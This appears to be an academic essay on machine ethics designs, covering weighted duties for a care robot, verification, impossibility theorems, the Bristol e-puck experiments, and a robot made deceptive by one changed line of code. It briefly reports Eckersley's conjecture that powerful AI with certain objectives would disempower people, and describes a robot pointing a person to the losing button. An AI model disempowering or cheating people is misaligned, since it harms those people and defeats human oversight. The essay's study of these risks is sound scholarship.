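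Emotion may also help soldiers recognise harmless people. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on autonomous weapons, gives the example of a mother who runs shouting towards her children because they are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier may recognise her fear, whereas a robot might register two armed people and a third approaching fast.

The human baseline in Arkin's comparison is also rather selective. Warner and colleagues studied an ethics course of 60 to 90 minutes, in which officers showed clips from films such as *Platoon* and discussed them with their troops. Before the course, 13.6% of the soldiers surveyed reported damaging or destroying private property unnecessarily, and 36.0% said they would report a unit member who mistreated a noncombatant. Three months afterward, the figures were 5.0% and 58.9%. These were self-reports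 from two separate samples with no untrained comparison group, and the course may partly have taught soldiers what to say. Still, if a short course can produce even part of this change, the 2006 figures are a poor measure of how ethically soldiers can behave.

Many of those figures also measure attitudes. According to the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*, the acting surgeon general said troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the 10% who reported mistreatment or damage, but she was right that approving of torture is different from committing it.

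Nobody has yet built the robot in this comparison. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) points out that Arkin's software depends entirely on perception systems that others have yet to develop, and cannot by itself tell a baby from a wounded soldier. Sharkey, a roboticist who wants a ban, is also unimpressed that the robot would feel no fear, since he says a landmine and his washing machine don't feel any either.

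Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, concedes much of this. He expects robots to outperform soldiers only in narrow, well-defined situations, and "not soon and not easily", and he supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. He also expects these robots to serve in wars between states rather than in counterinsurgency, the kind of war where the Army collected its survey figures. His argument is strongest for tasks where a machine can reliably get the facts and where anger or fear is a main cause of human error. Responding to Patty's refusal might be such a task, if her nurses were often short-tempered.

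### Rule checking

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) identifies 48 designs for artificial moral agents that someone had built or described in enough detail to build. It uses an older division into top-down designs, in which the designer installs an ethical theory; bottom-up designs, which learn from cases or experience; and hybrids of the two.

The simplest top-down design checks each proposed action against a list of rules. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, stresses that such an agent does little ethical reasoning, because the designer chooses the rules, perhaps out of respect for the moral law, and the agent merely follows them. The designer also faces two problems long familiar in law, that rules can conflict and that nobody can foresee every exception. Legislators often respond by writing vague terms such as "reasonable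 cause" and leaving the courts to apply them, but a robot alone with a patient cannot ask a court to interpret its rules.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, propose a more elaborate version. They write ethical principles in quantified modal logic, a formal language that can express what is possible or necessary as well as what is true. Each of the robot's options is an action plan of the form "if the facts are such and such, do A". Applying a principle to a plan produces a "test proposition", which must be true for the plan to be ethical.

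Suppose SAM plans to tell Patty that her pill is a sweet whenever she refuses it. One of the principles that Kim and colleagues formalise concerns whether everyone could act on the same plan. For SAM, the proposition to test might be that if every care robot told this lie, patients would still believe them. Logic can produce that proposition but cannot show how patients would react, so Kim and colleagues would use machine learning and observation to find out.

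Kim and colleagues do not want a machine to learn its principles from human behaviour. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter and began to post racist and misogynistic remarks when its users did. They argue that training a machine on ethicists wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, citing Schwitzgebel and Cushman's finding that philosophers' verdicts also shift with how cases are worded and ordered. Kim and colleagues instead take their principles from deontological ethics, and explain only briefly why they find them reasonable.

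### Outcome prediction

Bench-Capon uses a scenario based on the fable of the ant and the grasshopper to show that the designer of an agent that maximises expected utility must decide more than the values of the outcomes. In summer, each agent either works or plays. An agent that works loses pleasure but builds up a store of food. In winter, an agent that played has nothing to eat and must ask a worker for food. It dies if the worker refuses.

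An agent that predicts only the next step will play, because play brings immediate pleasure. One that looks ahead to winter has to estimate what the others will do, since everyone dies if everyone plays. Even an agent with a perfect forecast might not choose to work, because it could value a short and merry life over a long one. Bench-Capon therefore suggests using the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs to rank basic needs such as food above pleasure.

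In winter, a worker can give its surplus food to a starving player or feast on it. If the worker compares the results of this one act, it gives the food away, because saving a life is worth more than a feast. If it compares the results of always feeding those who chose not to work, it may refuse, because that rule could encourage idleness. Both calculations maximise expected value, and the designer has to choose between them.

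Real situations have far more branches than this. The utilitarian Jeremy Bentham did not expect anyone to calculate every consequence before every moral judgement. Pontier and Hoorn think that doing so in complex situations would take too much computation for a machine. Their robot uses moral duties as a shortcut for estimating how much good an action does.

### Weighted duties

Pontier and Hoorn's program scores each available action with this formula:

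Morality(action) = Σ over duties of [belief that the action serves the duty × weight of the duty]

The belief ranges from −1 (the action completely frustrates the duty) to +1 (the action completely fulfils it). The program multiplies each belief by the weight of its duty, adds the products, and chooses the action with the highest total. The weights are 1 for autonomy (respect for the patient's choice), 0.74 for non-maleficence (avoiding harm), and 0.52 for beneficence (doing good).

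Pontier and Hoorn derived the order of the weights from a rule that the Andersons described as a consensus in medical ethics. Under this rule, a health worker should challenge a patient's decision only if it is less than fully autonomous and would lead to harm or a severe loss of benefit. Autonomy therefore has the highest weight, and harm outweighs lost benefit because any harm is enough to justify a challenge, while a loss of benefit must be severe.

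They tested the program on six refusals of treatment that the ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock analysed in *Deciding for Others* (1989). In each case, the health worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

| Refusal | Ethicists' verdict | Score for trying again | Score for accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, refused from irrational fear | Try again | 0.76 | −0.76 |
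| Life-saving antibiotic, refused on religious grounds | Accept | 0.76 | 1.74 |
| Antibiotic against mild complications, refused on religious grounds | Accept | 0.13 | 2.37 |
| Medicine that only eases symptoms, refused because of false rumours | Accept | −0.24 | 0.24 |
| Chemotherapy for a few more months of life, refused by a patient who denies having cancer | Try again | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| Simple facial surgery, refused by a patient whose doctor suspects depression | Try again | 0.02 | −0.02 |

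These scores are calculated exactly from the weights; some of the published ones differ by up to 0.04. The program agreed with the ethicists in all six cases, but in the second only because Pontier and Hoorn added a rule that gives 2 extra points to any action that fully respects autonomy. The formula alone gives accepting a score of −0.26, so without the rule the robot would have kept pressing a man to act against his long-standing religious beliefs.

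Better weights would not have made the rule unnecessary. Set the weight of autonomy at 1 and call the other two weights h, for avoiding harm, and g, for doing good. In the chemotherapy case, trying again has effects of −0.5, +0.5 and +0.5 on the three duties, and accepting has the opposite effects. In the religious refusal of the life-saving antibiotic, accepting has effects of +1, −1 and −1, and trying again has −0.5, +1 and +1. To match the ethicists, the weights must satisfy both of these conditions:

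Chemotherapy: −0.5 + 0.5(h + g) > 0.5 − 0.5(h + g), so h + g > 1

Religious refusal: 1 − (h + g) > −0.5 + (h + g), so h + g < 0.75

No pair of weights can do this. The Andersons and their colleague Chris Armen argued in 2006 that simple weights could not capture how duties relate to one another, and these two cases support their claim.

The perfect match with the ethicists is weaker evidence than it seems. Pontier and Hoorn took the effects of each action from Buchanan and Brock's analysis, so people had already judged how autonomous each patient was and how much harm was at stake. They also added the extra rule to fit one of the six cases, and did not test the result on new ones. They admit that most laypeople might want to question a refusal of life-saving medicine. They also wonder whether the religious patient is fully autonomous, since a religious leader may be pressuring him. If he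 isn't, perhaps the robot should try again.

### A worked example and its consistency

The following numbers for SAM and Patty are invented for illustration. Respecting Patty's choice has a weight of 0.4, avoiding harm 0.4 and doing good 0.2. Accepting her refusal fully respects her choice (+1), but it risks harm (−0.6) and loses some of the benefit of the medicine (−0.5). Repeating the request and the reasons for it intrudes on her choice (−0.5), but makes harm less likely (+0.5) and benefit more likely (+0.5).

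Accept: 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.6) + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.06

Press: 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

SAM presses Patty, but with Pontier and Hoorn's extra rule, accepting would score 2.06 and SAM would leave her alone. The margin is only 0.04, so slightly different weights could also reverse the decision.

This design is repeatable, because the same input numbers always produce 0.06 and 0.10, provided that the program does not learn between runs or break ties at random. It is also coherent within any one decision. Each option gets a single number, so SAM cannot rank its options in a circle. A list of rules does not guarantee this coherence. "Never override a patient" and "never leave a dose untaken" may together leave SAM with no permitted action.

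Invariance holds only after someone or something has turned the situation into numbers. After that, Patty's wording and tone cannot affect the result. A designer who gives every life the same value also avoids the puzzle of the 800 lives, because the two programmes then tie under both descriptions. But a language program that supplied SAM's numbers might estimate the harm at −0.6 when Patty says "I won't take it" and at −0.4 when she says "I'm not taking it". Accepting would then score 0.14, and SAM would stop pressing because her wording changed.

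### Ranked reasons in reinforcement learning

Unlike most of the machines described so far, many newer agents learn how to act. They do this through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns which behaviour brings the most reward. A designer can add rewards for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones. In her master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) observes that this commits the designer to something close to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong. She describes an alternative in which the agent acts on moral reasons and ranks them when they conflict.

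Her test case is a simulated delivery robot that has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. People on the bridge may fall into the water, where they will soon drown unless the robot rescues them. The robot may also knock someone in if it collides with them. The design works as follows:

1. The agent registers morally relevant facts, such as a person in the water or a person on the bridge.
2. Default rules turn these facts into obligations. A person in the water gives the agent an obligation to attempt a rescue, and a person on the bridge gives it an obligation not to push them off. The rules are defeasible, meaning that a stronger reason can override each of them.
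3. If the agent cannot meet both obligations, a priority ordering determines which one it follows.
4. Separate components carry out the result. For a prohibition, the agent can use shielding, a filter that removes forbidden actions before it can choose them. For a rescue, it uses a neural network trained for that task.
5. When the agent has no moral obligation to fulfil, it delivers the package.

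The agent learns its rules and their ranking from a "moral judge", which could be a group of people with a stake in the system, though in Dargasz's prototype it was a program. If the agent ignores a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds the missing rule. When rules conflict, the agent learns from the judge's feedback which one takes priority.

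Ranking reasons differs from weighing duties. If SAM ranked "respect a refusal" above "prevent harm", no amount of harm would change its decision, whereas enough harm would change it under the weighted sum. A ranking makes it easier to explain what the agent did and why, but does not by itself account for how likely or how bad the consequences are, which Dargasz discusses as a problem for the approach.

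Dargasz's own example shows how much the agent's behavior depends on the judge who teaches it. An agent that has learned to rank rescue above not pushing may knock one person into the hazardous water on its way to save another. She thinks this is arguably sound reasoning that makes the action justifiable. Many people would disagree, since the robot would endanger one person to save one other. A judge who shared their view would have taught the opposite ranking, and the agent would have followed that instead.

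In early simulations, the prototype learned its rules from feedback and acted on the obligations it derived from them. Dargasz found limitations in both the design and her implementation. She expects an agent of this kind to be robust, because it can apply the same reasons wherever it finds the same morally relevant facts. That would be a form of invariance, and it depends on the agent detecting those facts in unfamiliar surroundings. Repeatability holds only between the judge's corrections, which are meant to change how the agent responds to the same case.

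### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program, or a model of it, has a stated property for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the cases someone thought to try. Rational architectures suit formal verification because their designers can write down the steps that lead to each choice.

Pontier and Hoorn added their extra rule to ensure that the robot never questions a fully autonomous decision. Accepting such a decision scores at least 1 − 0.74 − 0.52 + 2 = 1.74, even if it does the greatest possible harm and loses the greatest possible benefit. In all six of their cases, trying again had an effect of −0.5 on autonomy, so it could score at most −0.5 + 0.74 + 0.52 = 0.76. As long as that effect stays at −0.5, accepting always scores higher, even in untested cases.

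The same arithmetic also shows a gap. If the robot can explain the risks once more, its designer might decide that this partly supports the patient's autonomy (+0.5) and fully serves the other two duties. Explaining then scores 0.5 + 0.74 + 0.52 = 1.76, just above 1.74, so in the worst case the robot questions the decision. An attempt at a general proof would expose this gap, which none of the six test cases could have done.

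Researchers have applied the method to more complicated agents. In 2016, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues proved that a program they had written would choose the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs and the ethical policy they had supplied. The proof does not show that the policy is right or that the beliefs are true.

An agent's false or incomplete beliefs can get people killed. Sharkey describes the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that loiters in the air until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database of friendly radars, and dives at any radar that isn't listed. Even if an engineer proved that the Harpy never attacks a listed radar, it could still attack a school with an unlisted radar on its roof, because it cannot tell a school from an anti-aircraft station.

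Sometimes designers cannot state the property they want to prove. Soldiers must distinguish combatants from civilians, but Sharkey notes that the laws of war do not define a civilian in terms a programmer could use. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant.

Learned components are even harder to verify. A designer could prove that the shield on Dargasz's robot blocks every move that would push someone off the bridge, given an accurate model of how the robot and the people move. To prove that the robot will rescue anyone who falls in, the designer would also have to account for the trained network and show that the robot always reaches the person in time.

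## Why a consistent procedure can still act wrongly

A machine that never gets tired or angry can still act wrongly. Its designer may give it bad numbers or conflicting principles. It may be unable to finish its calculations or predict what will happen, or someone may alter it to do harm. Defenders of rational designs usually reply that engineers can trace such errors and correct them in every copy of the machine.

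### Small changes in the weights

SAM gave a weight of 0.4 to respecting Patty's choice, 0.4 to avoiding harm and 0.2 to doing good. It scored pressing her at 0.10 and accepting her refusal at 0.06, so it pressed her. Another designer who cares slightly more about patients' choices might set the weights at 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 and leave everything else the same.

Accept: 0.45 × 1 + 0.35 × (−0.6) + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.14

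Press: 0.45 × (−0.5) + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05

SAM now leaves Patty alone. Both versions are repeatable, and each ranks its options coherently. But they give opposite answers about the same woman and pill, so unless both answers are acceptable, one version is wrong every time.

An even smaller change would have changed the verdict. If the weight for doing good stays at 0.2 and the other two share the remaining 0.8, the verdict flips when the weight for Patty's choice passes about 0.415. It is hard to imagine an argument that 0.41 is correct and 0.42 is not. Pontier and Hoorn could get the order of their weights from a consensus in medical ethics, but that consensus doesn't determine their exact values.

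A small change in the estimated harm can also flip the verdict, as happened with the two wordings of Patty's refusal. Designers can bring their own biases to the numbers they choose. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that human bias enters learning systems through their data and rule-based systems through their rules. A designer who hates being nagged may give autonomy a high weight without noticing why.

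The rationalist can fairly reply that because the formula is explicit, an engineer can work out the 0.415 threshold before SAM enters anyone's home. She can also have SAM call a nurse whenever the two scores are within, say, 0.1 of each other, which would happen with either set of weights above. If Patty's family complains, the engineer can see which term decided the outcome, whereas a nurse who snaps at a patient may not know why she did it. Kim and colleagues largely agree with Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, who argued in 2017 that building systems to uphold explicit principles is more ethical than building ones that are less transparent and harder to correct. But the engineer's check only shows that the decision is close, and someone still has to choose between 0.40 and 0.45.

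### Principles that cannot all hold

Philosophers have proved that some sets of firmly held principles are impossible to satisfy together, so a designer cannot always avoid weights by building a machine that satisfies every principle people firmly hold. Many of these proofs come from population ethics, the study of how to compare possible populations that differ in how many people exist and how well their lives go. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) applies them to the objectives of machines.

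The simplest theorem he presents is by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. It has four conditions, each with the proviso that other things are equal:

- *Quality.* There is at least one population, with everyone equally and very well off, that is at least as good as any population whose members all have lives barely worth living.
- *Inequality aversion.* Pick a high, a middle and a low level of welfare. For any group at the high level, there is some larger group at the low level such that putting everyone at the middle level would be at least as good as leaving the two groups unequal.
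- *Egalitarian dominance.* A perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.
- *Dominance addition.* Making everyone in a population better off, and adding people whose lives are worth living, does not make the population worse.

Each condition is hard to reject, but no complete ranking of populations satisfies all four. Some invented numbers show why.

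| Population | Members and their welfare |
|---|---|
| A | A group of people, all at 100 |
| B | The same people, now at 101, plus an enormous crowd at 1 |
| C | As many people as in B, all at 2 |
| D | As many people as in B, all at 3 |

Dominance addition makes B at least as good as A. If the crowd is large enough, inequality aversion makes C at least as good as B. Egalitarian dominance makes D better than C, so D is better than A. But the lives in D are barely worth living, so if A is the population that satisfies the quality condition, A is at least as good as D. A machine that gives every population a single score can't rank them in a circle, so it must break at least one of the conditions.

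Eckersley considers several responses to the theorem. One is to set an exchange rate between objectives such as total and average well-being. However, a rate that seems sensible for today's population could fail if technology allowed a much larger population, because the total would grow until the average hardly mattered. Another is to let the machine learn its objective from people, but if what it learns is still a complete ranking, the theorem still applies. Some philosophers give up one of the principles and accept that a huge population of people with barely worthwhile lives could be better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree about it so much.

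He proposes uncertain objectives instead, which can take two forms. In one, the machine may leave some comparisons open, as a person does when torn between two goods. It has to leave at least two of the comparisons in the circle open, because if it leaves open only the one between A and D, the other three still imply that D is better.

In the other form, the machine gives each comparison a probability, such as a 70% chance that B is better than A. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking each condition add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is ¼ or more. For a circle of n comparisons, the corresponding limit is 1/n. The machine could then take the action most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by a set margin, and otherwise ask a person.

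Eckersley also conjectures, but doesn't prove, that powerful machines whose open-ended objectives are certain would almost always try to disempower people who might get in the way, while machines with uncertain objectives would mostly leave them alone.

The remedy has its own difficulties. Eckersley lists several things an undecided machine could do, including nothing, choosing at random and looking harder for a better option, but he admits that none is ideal. Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that declining to act is also a moral decision, as the debate about active and passive euthanasia shows. If SAM is still waiting for a supervisor when the time for Patty's dose passes, she misses her medicine anyway. Something must also supply the probabilities, and a language model that did so might be overconfident.

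SAM does not decide how many people will exist, so this particular theorem hardly affects it. Eckersley is more concerned about weapons, tools that assess defendants' risk to society, and systems that trade off different people's life span, quality of life and fertility when they allocate doctors' time and laboratory tests. He expects similar conflicts between other goods, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness. Researchers have proved some impossibility results about fairness, but his broader claim is still a guess.

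A rationalist can point out that the theorem is about rankings, so it applies to people as well as machines. A person who accepts all four conditions has the same problem and has probably never noticed, whereas others can check a written objective to see which condition it breaks. This is a fair defence of explicit objectives, but even on this view, a machine could reason without error and still violate a principle that its designer firmly believes.

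### Problems too large to compute

Even if a designer found the right objective, the machine would still have to work out what to do. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) surveys how quickly moral problems become too hard for any computer to solve.

In his opening example, someone at a salad bar could rate each ingredient and take everything with a high rating. This is quick, but it puts sun-dried tomatoes on pineapple. To be sure of the best salad, one has to consider every combination. Actions also affect one another when combined. SAM might help by repeating its reminder or by phoning Patty's daughter, but if it does both, Patty may feel that they are ganging up on her. The order can matter too, since a call before the reminder may feel quite different from a call after it.

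The table shows how many options an agent must compare to be sure of finding the best one. Stenseke gives the number of plans for four actions, and the larger figures follow from his formulas.

| Available actions | Single actions | Plans, ignoring order | Plans, counting order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about 210 years to get through the last of these, even if an "oracle" instantly gave the value of any plan and no plan repeated an action.

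Without an oracle, the machine has to predict the consequences itself. Many of the standard methods require solving "NP-hard" problems. A fast general method for solving any one of these would also provide one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. Planning is harder still if the machine can observe only part of its surroundings and must plan over an unlimited future, because no program can then find the best plan in every case.

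Rules do not avoid this problem. Even in the simplest formal logic, no known method can quickly check, for every set of statements, whether they can all be true together. In first-order logic, which can express claims about "every patient" or "some patient", no program can answer that question in every case. The logic that Kim and colleagues use for their principles includes first-order logic, so it has the same limit, although the particular test propositions they derive may be easy to check.

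Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, but people presumably can't compute the best of 6.6 × 10¹⁸ plans either. His results also mostly concern the worst case, and he acknowledges that small problems remain manageable. If SAM has only four possible actions, it needs to compare at most 64 plans. Many hard problems also have some structure that a program can exploit, and Stenseke adds that learning systems do much better in practice than theory can explain.

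Designers therefore settle for approximations, which can lead to morally worse acts. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe "calculative rationality", in which an agent would eventually find the best act but may find it too late. An approximate method gives an answer in time, and some methods guarantee an answer within a fixed distance of the best one. Stenseke imagines a dilemma in which the best solution has a moral value of 100 and the best approximation has a value of 50. If each unit of value is a life saved, the approximation saves half as many people. For several of the problems he surveys, even finding a good approximation is NP-hard.

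*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a robot, built by roboticists in Bristol, that simulated the results of possible actions before choosing one. The first version divided the space around the robot into a finite number of positions and evaluated every possible action. A later version evaluated only a sample of the actions.

In principle, an engineer can decide how much accuracy to give up and recover some of it with a faster computer. But approximation makes errors harder to trace. If the robot never sampled the best action, its log will show that it chose correctly among the options it considered. A robot that has to act in seconds also needs some way to decide which options to consider. In Damasio's theory, emotion does this for people, though a designer could use an unemotional rule of thumb instead.

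### The robot that dithered

The first of the Bristol robots faced a problem simple enough to compute in full, and it still failed in many of its runs. In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, a "consequence engine", a simulator that predicted how each possible action would affect the robot and others nearby. Other e-pucks stood in for humans. They drove straight towards a virtual hole that they could not detect, and swerved only to avoid collisions.

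The robot had a destination of its own, placed so that it had to steer around the hole. It was meant to follow a short rule:

1. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, choose an action that is safe for the robot.
2. Otherwise, choose the action that leaves the human least unsafe.

In the abstract version of the design, an outcome scores 0 if the human is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. The robot should therefore risk a collision to prevent a fall. The physical robot approximated these scores with a weighted sum of distances and dangers.

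The blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014) describes three trials. Alone, the robot avoided the hole and reached its destination. When a single other e-puck, standing in for a human, headed for the hole, the robot left its course and got in the way, making the e-puck swerve to safety every time.

The roboticists felt that a paper needed to show more than a working robot, so they added a second stand-in human. They arranged the start so that the robot would detect both at about the same time, and ran the trial 33 times.

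| Result | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rescued both | 3 | 9% |
| Rescued one | 16 | 48% |
| Rescued neither | 14 | 42% |

The robot had enough time to rescue at least one of the two. Videos showed that it often rescued neither because it set off towards one, detected the other almost immediately, and turned. By the time it stopped switching between them, it was too late to reach either before they got to the hole.

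Each turn may have been the best choice at that instant, according to the robot's scores, but together the turns were worse than picking either e-puck and sticking with it. The rule gives no extra weight to a rescue already under way. The experiment also shows that a repeatable procedure guarantees little about results outside a computer. The program stayed the same, but small differences in position and timing determined whether the robot saved two e-pucks, one or none.

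A robot that calculates need not dither. The team deliberately gave the robot no rule for choosing between the two people, partly because they thought ethicists should write it and partly to test the robot on a balanced dilemma. An engineer could add a bonus for continuing the current action, so that the robot would change course only for a clearly better option. The engineer would then have one more weight to choose. If the bonus is too small, the robot still dithers, and if it is too large, the robot may continue towards one person when the other is much closer to the edge.

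### Correct priorities and bad results

A proof of the robot's priorities would not have prevented this kind of failure. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the consequence engine so that they could verify it by model checking, a method that explores every possible run of a program. They tested the engine with four abstract actions and every possible combination of outcomes, and proved that it never selected an action it predicted would send a human into the hole unless it predicted the same result for all the other actions.

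They also placed the engine in a simulation, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. One human never fell in, and the other fell in with a probability of 0.719.

The cause was the robot's first move. It could not reach its goal in one step, and it could not yet tell that anyone was in danger, so it went to the safe square closest to the goal, in the far corner. This put the hole between the robot and the second human, so the robot had no safe straight path to that human when the danger appeared. The engine followed its priorities correctly at every step, but it simulated only one action at a time, so it could not detect that a harmless move now would leave it with only bad moves later. An agent in Bench-Capon's fable that predicts only the next step starves for much the same reason.

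The figure of 0.719 is a poor guide to real robots, because the grid was far cruder than the physical experiment. The exercise is still good evidence for the rationalist's reply, because Dennis and colleagues could identify exactly which move caused the problem. They also note that a different way of choosing the robot's moves would have changed the outcome.

*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) uses Petri nets, which are mathematically precise diagrams of states and transitions, to specify and check ethical decision models. It also describes the Andersons' "ethical Turing test", which compares the machine's choice of action in a dilemma with an ethicist's. Verification can show that a machine departs from its rules, while the Andersons' test can suggest that the rules themselves are wrong, if the ethicist is right.

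### One changed line

All the failures described so far happened despite good intentions. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) showed that it takes little work to turn a helpful robot into a harmful one.

They imagined a woman playing a shell game against a swindler, with a robot called Walter that can see which cup hides the ball. In the laboratory version, two Nao robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall, stood in for the woman and Walter. Two places on the floor served as buttons and replaced the cups. One was correct and the other incorrect, and only Walter knew which was which.

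About once a second, Walter did the following:

1. It estimated which button the woman was heading for from her direction of movement.
2. It considered five actions: going to the left or right button, pointing to the left or right button, and doing nothing.
3. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action, on the assumption that the woman would go wherever it pointed.
4. It gave each predicted outcome a value, and carried out the action with the highest value if the gap between the highest and lowest values exceeded 0.2.

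For each outcome, Walter calculated one value for the woman, q_h, and one for itself, q_e. Both came from the same formula, in which d is the final distance in metres from the incorrect button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

The value was about 0.08 at the incorrect button and nearly 1 at a distance of one metre from it. One line of code then determined the outcome's overall value, and Vanderelst and Winfield changed only that line.

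| Version of Walter | Value of the outcome | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | q_h | Points to the correct button if the woman heads for the incorrect one |
| Competitive | q_e | Goes to the correct button itself, whatever she does |
| Aggressive | −q_h | Points to the incorrect button if she heads for the correct one |

The aggressive version had an unusually easy victim, because the other robot always went where Walter pointed. A person would probably stop trusting Walter after losing a few times. But the argument doesn't require a gullible victim. To help someone, a robot has to predict what she will do and which outcomes are good for her, and it can use the same predictions to cheat her.

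Emotion would not solve this problem. If Walter's helpfulness came from a variable that stood for compassion, someone could put a minus sign in front of that too. Vanderelst and Winfield expect ethical robots to need some understanding of people's weaknesses, desires and emotions, and that understanding would give an unscrupulous manufacturer more to exploit.

An auditor can spot a minus sign in front of a person's welfare in Walter's code, but would have much more trouble finding its equivalent in a large neural network. A swindler can find the line just as easily, though, and has no reason to let an auditor look. Vanderelst and Winfield consider a technical safeguard that would require each robot to confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and stop working if the check failed. They doubt this would deter determined designers or hackers, and conclude that the problem needs legislation.

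### The same error in every copy

Engineers who find an error in SAM can correct it in every copy with one update, which a hospital cannot do with its staff. This gives the rationalist one advantage, but every copy makes the same error until it is updated.

Suppose 10,000 copies of SAM have a faulty weight that makes them pressure patients who refuse medicine on religious grounds, and each robot meets one such refusal a week. If nobody notices for three weeks, the robots make 30,000 wrong decisions. Ten thousand nurses might make just as many mistakes, but they would make different ones. A patient whom one nurse badgers on Monday may have a more understanding nurse on Tuesday. SAM would badger that patient every day, and moving to another hospital that uses SAM wouldn't help.

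Differences between people also help expose mistakes. Two nurses who disagree about a refusal may discuss it and find that one of them has overlooked something. Two copies of SAM with the same inputs will always agree, so consulting a second copy cannot reveal a mistake. Someone has to compare SAM's decisions with something outside it, such as patients' complaints or an ethicist's judgement.

An error shared by many robots is easier to find than the same error made by one nurse, provided that someone collects complaints from all the hospitals and looks for patterns. If one wrong decision in 1,000 leads to a complaint, the 10,000 robots will produce about ten complaints a week, all about the same kind of refusal. A nurse who made this mistake once a week would draw a complaint about once every 19 years on average. Once the robots' error is found, the manufacturer can correct it overnight,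 but a careless update could spread a new error just as fast. It is therefore sensible to try each update on a few robots first.

Hospitals could also use several differently designed robots and have a person review the cases where they disagree. But for ordinary decisions, a patient's treatment would then depend on which robot she got, and avoiding that arbitrariness was one reason for wanting a consistent machine.

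Correction works best when people can agree that something has gone wrong. Anyone who watches the videos can see that a robot has failed if it saves neither e-puck, and nobody would defend Walter's minus sign. It is much harder to say whether SAM should give Patty's choice a weight of 0.40 or 0.45. The manufacturer could quickly change that weight in every home without knowing whether the change was an improvement.

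## Agents whose decisions are changed by an internal emotional state

In an emotion-based architecture, a bad morning with Patty can change the robot's next decision because it leaves the robot in an emotional state that affects how it chooses. In a rational SAM, the weights stay the same until an engineer changes them.

### From appraisal to action

In most of these designs, the agent appraises an event and accordingly raises or lowers a stored number that represents an emotion. That number then changes the weights on the agent's options, removes some options, or alters what the agent learns.

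A simple rule for the stored number g is:

new g = λ × old g + e

Here e is the result of the latest appraisal, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state carries over to the next step. If λ is 1, the state never fades on its own. If λ is 0.5, the state halves at each step unless a new event adds to it.

In *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*, the roboticist Matthias Scheutz describes a fear state in a robot. A sensor inside the robot responds whenever something dangerous is near. A controller adds up these responses over time and produces a signal, and the stronger the signal, the harder the robot tries to avoid danger. This requires only a feedback circuit, not a concept of danger. An agent that worries about whether it will finish a grant proposal in time is much harder to build, because it has to represent the proposal, the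 deadline, why the grant matters, what is causing the delay and what it could do about it. Scheutz found very few working systems with emotions this complex.

Li and colleagues give examples of what an agent's emotional state can change. In a robot planner called NEMO, it changes the order in which the robot carries out its subtasks. In another system, it changes how fast a robot drives and how close it comes to things. A model called EMA updates its emotions as it makes progress or meets threats, and uses them to decide whether to keep, adjust or abandon a goal.

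Scheutz argues that, contrary to common belief, a machine can make decisions both rationally and emotionally. It could compute expected utilities when it has time, and otherwise use its emotional state to pick an option that is good enough. Damasio described a similar role for somatic markers.

### The guilt adaptor

Arkin wants battlefield robots to lack fear and anger because he thinks these emotions weaken a soldier's restraint, but he has also designed a robot with guilt, which should strengthen restraint. *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) presented a prototype, and *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) explains it in detail.

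The adaptor works alongside an "ethical governor", a rule checker that blocks unlawful attacks before they happen. In one simulation, the governor stopped a drone from firing on enemy soldiers at a funeral, because it classed the cemetery as a protected cultural site. The adaptor deals with harm that happens anyway:

1. Before firing, the robot predicts the harm to civilians, friendly forces and civilian buildings.
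2. Afterwards, it estimates the actual harm from its own sensors and from reports by people on the ground.
3. If the actual harm exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the robot adds to its guilt. Criticism from its operators can also add to it.
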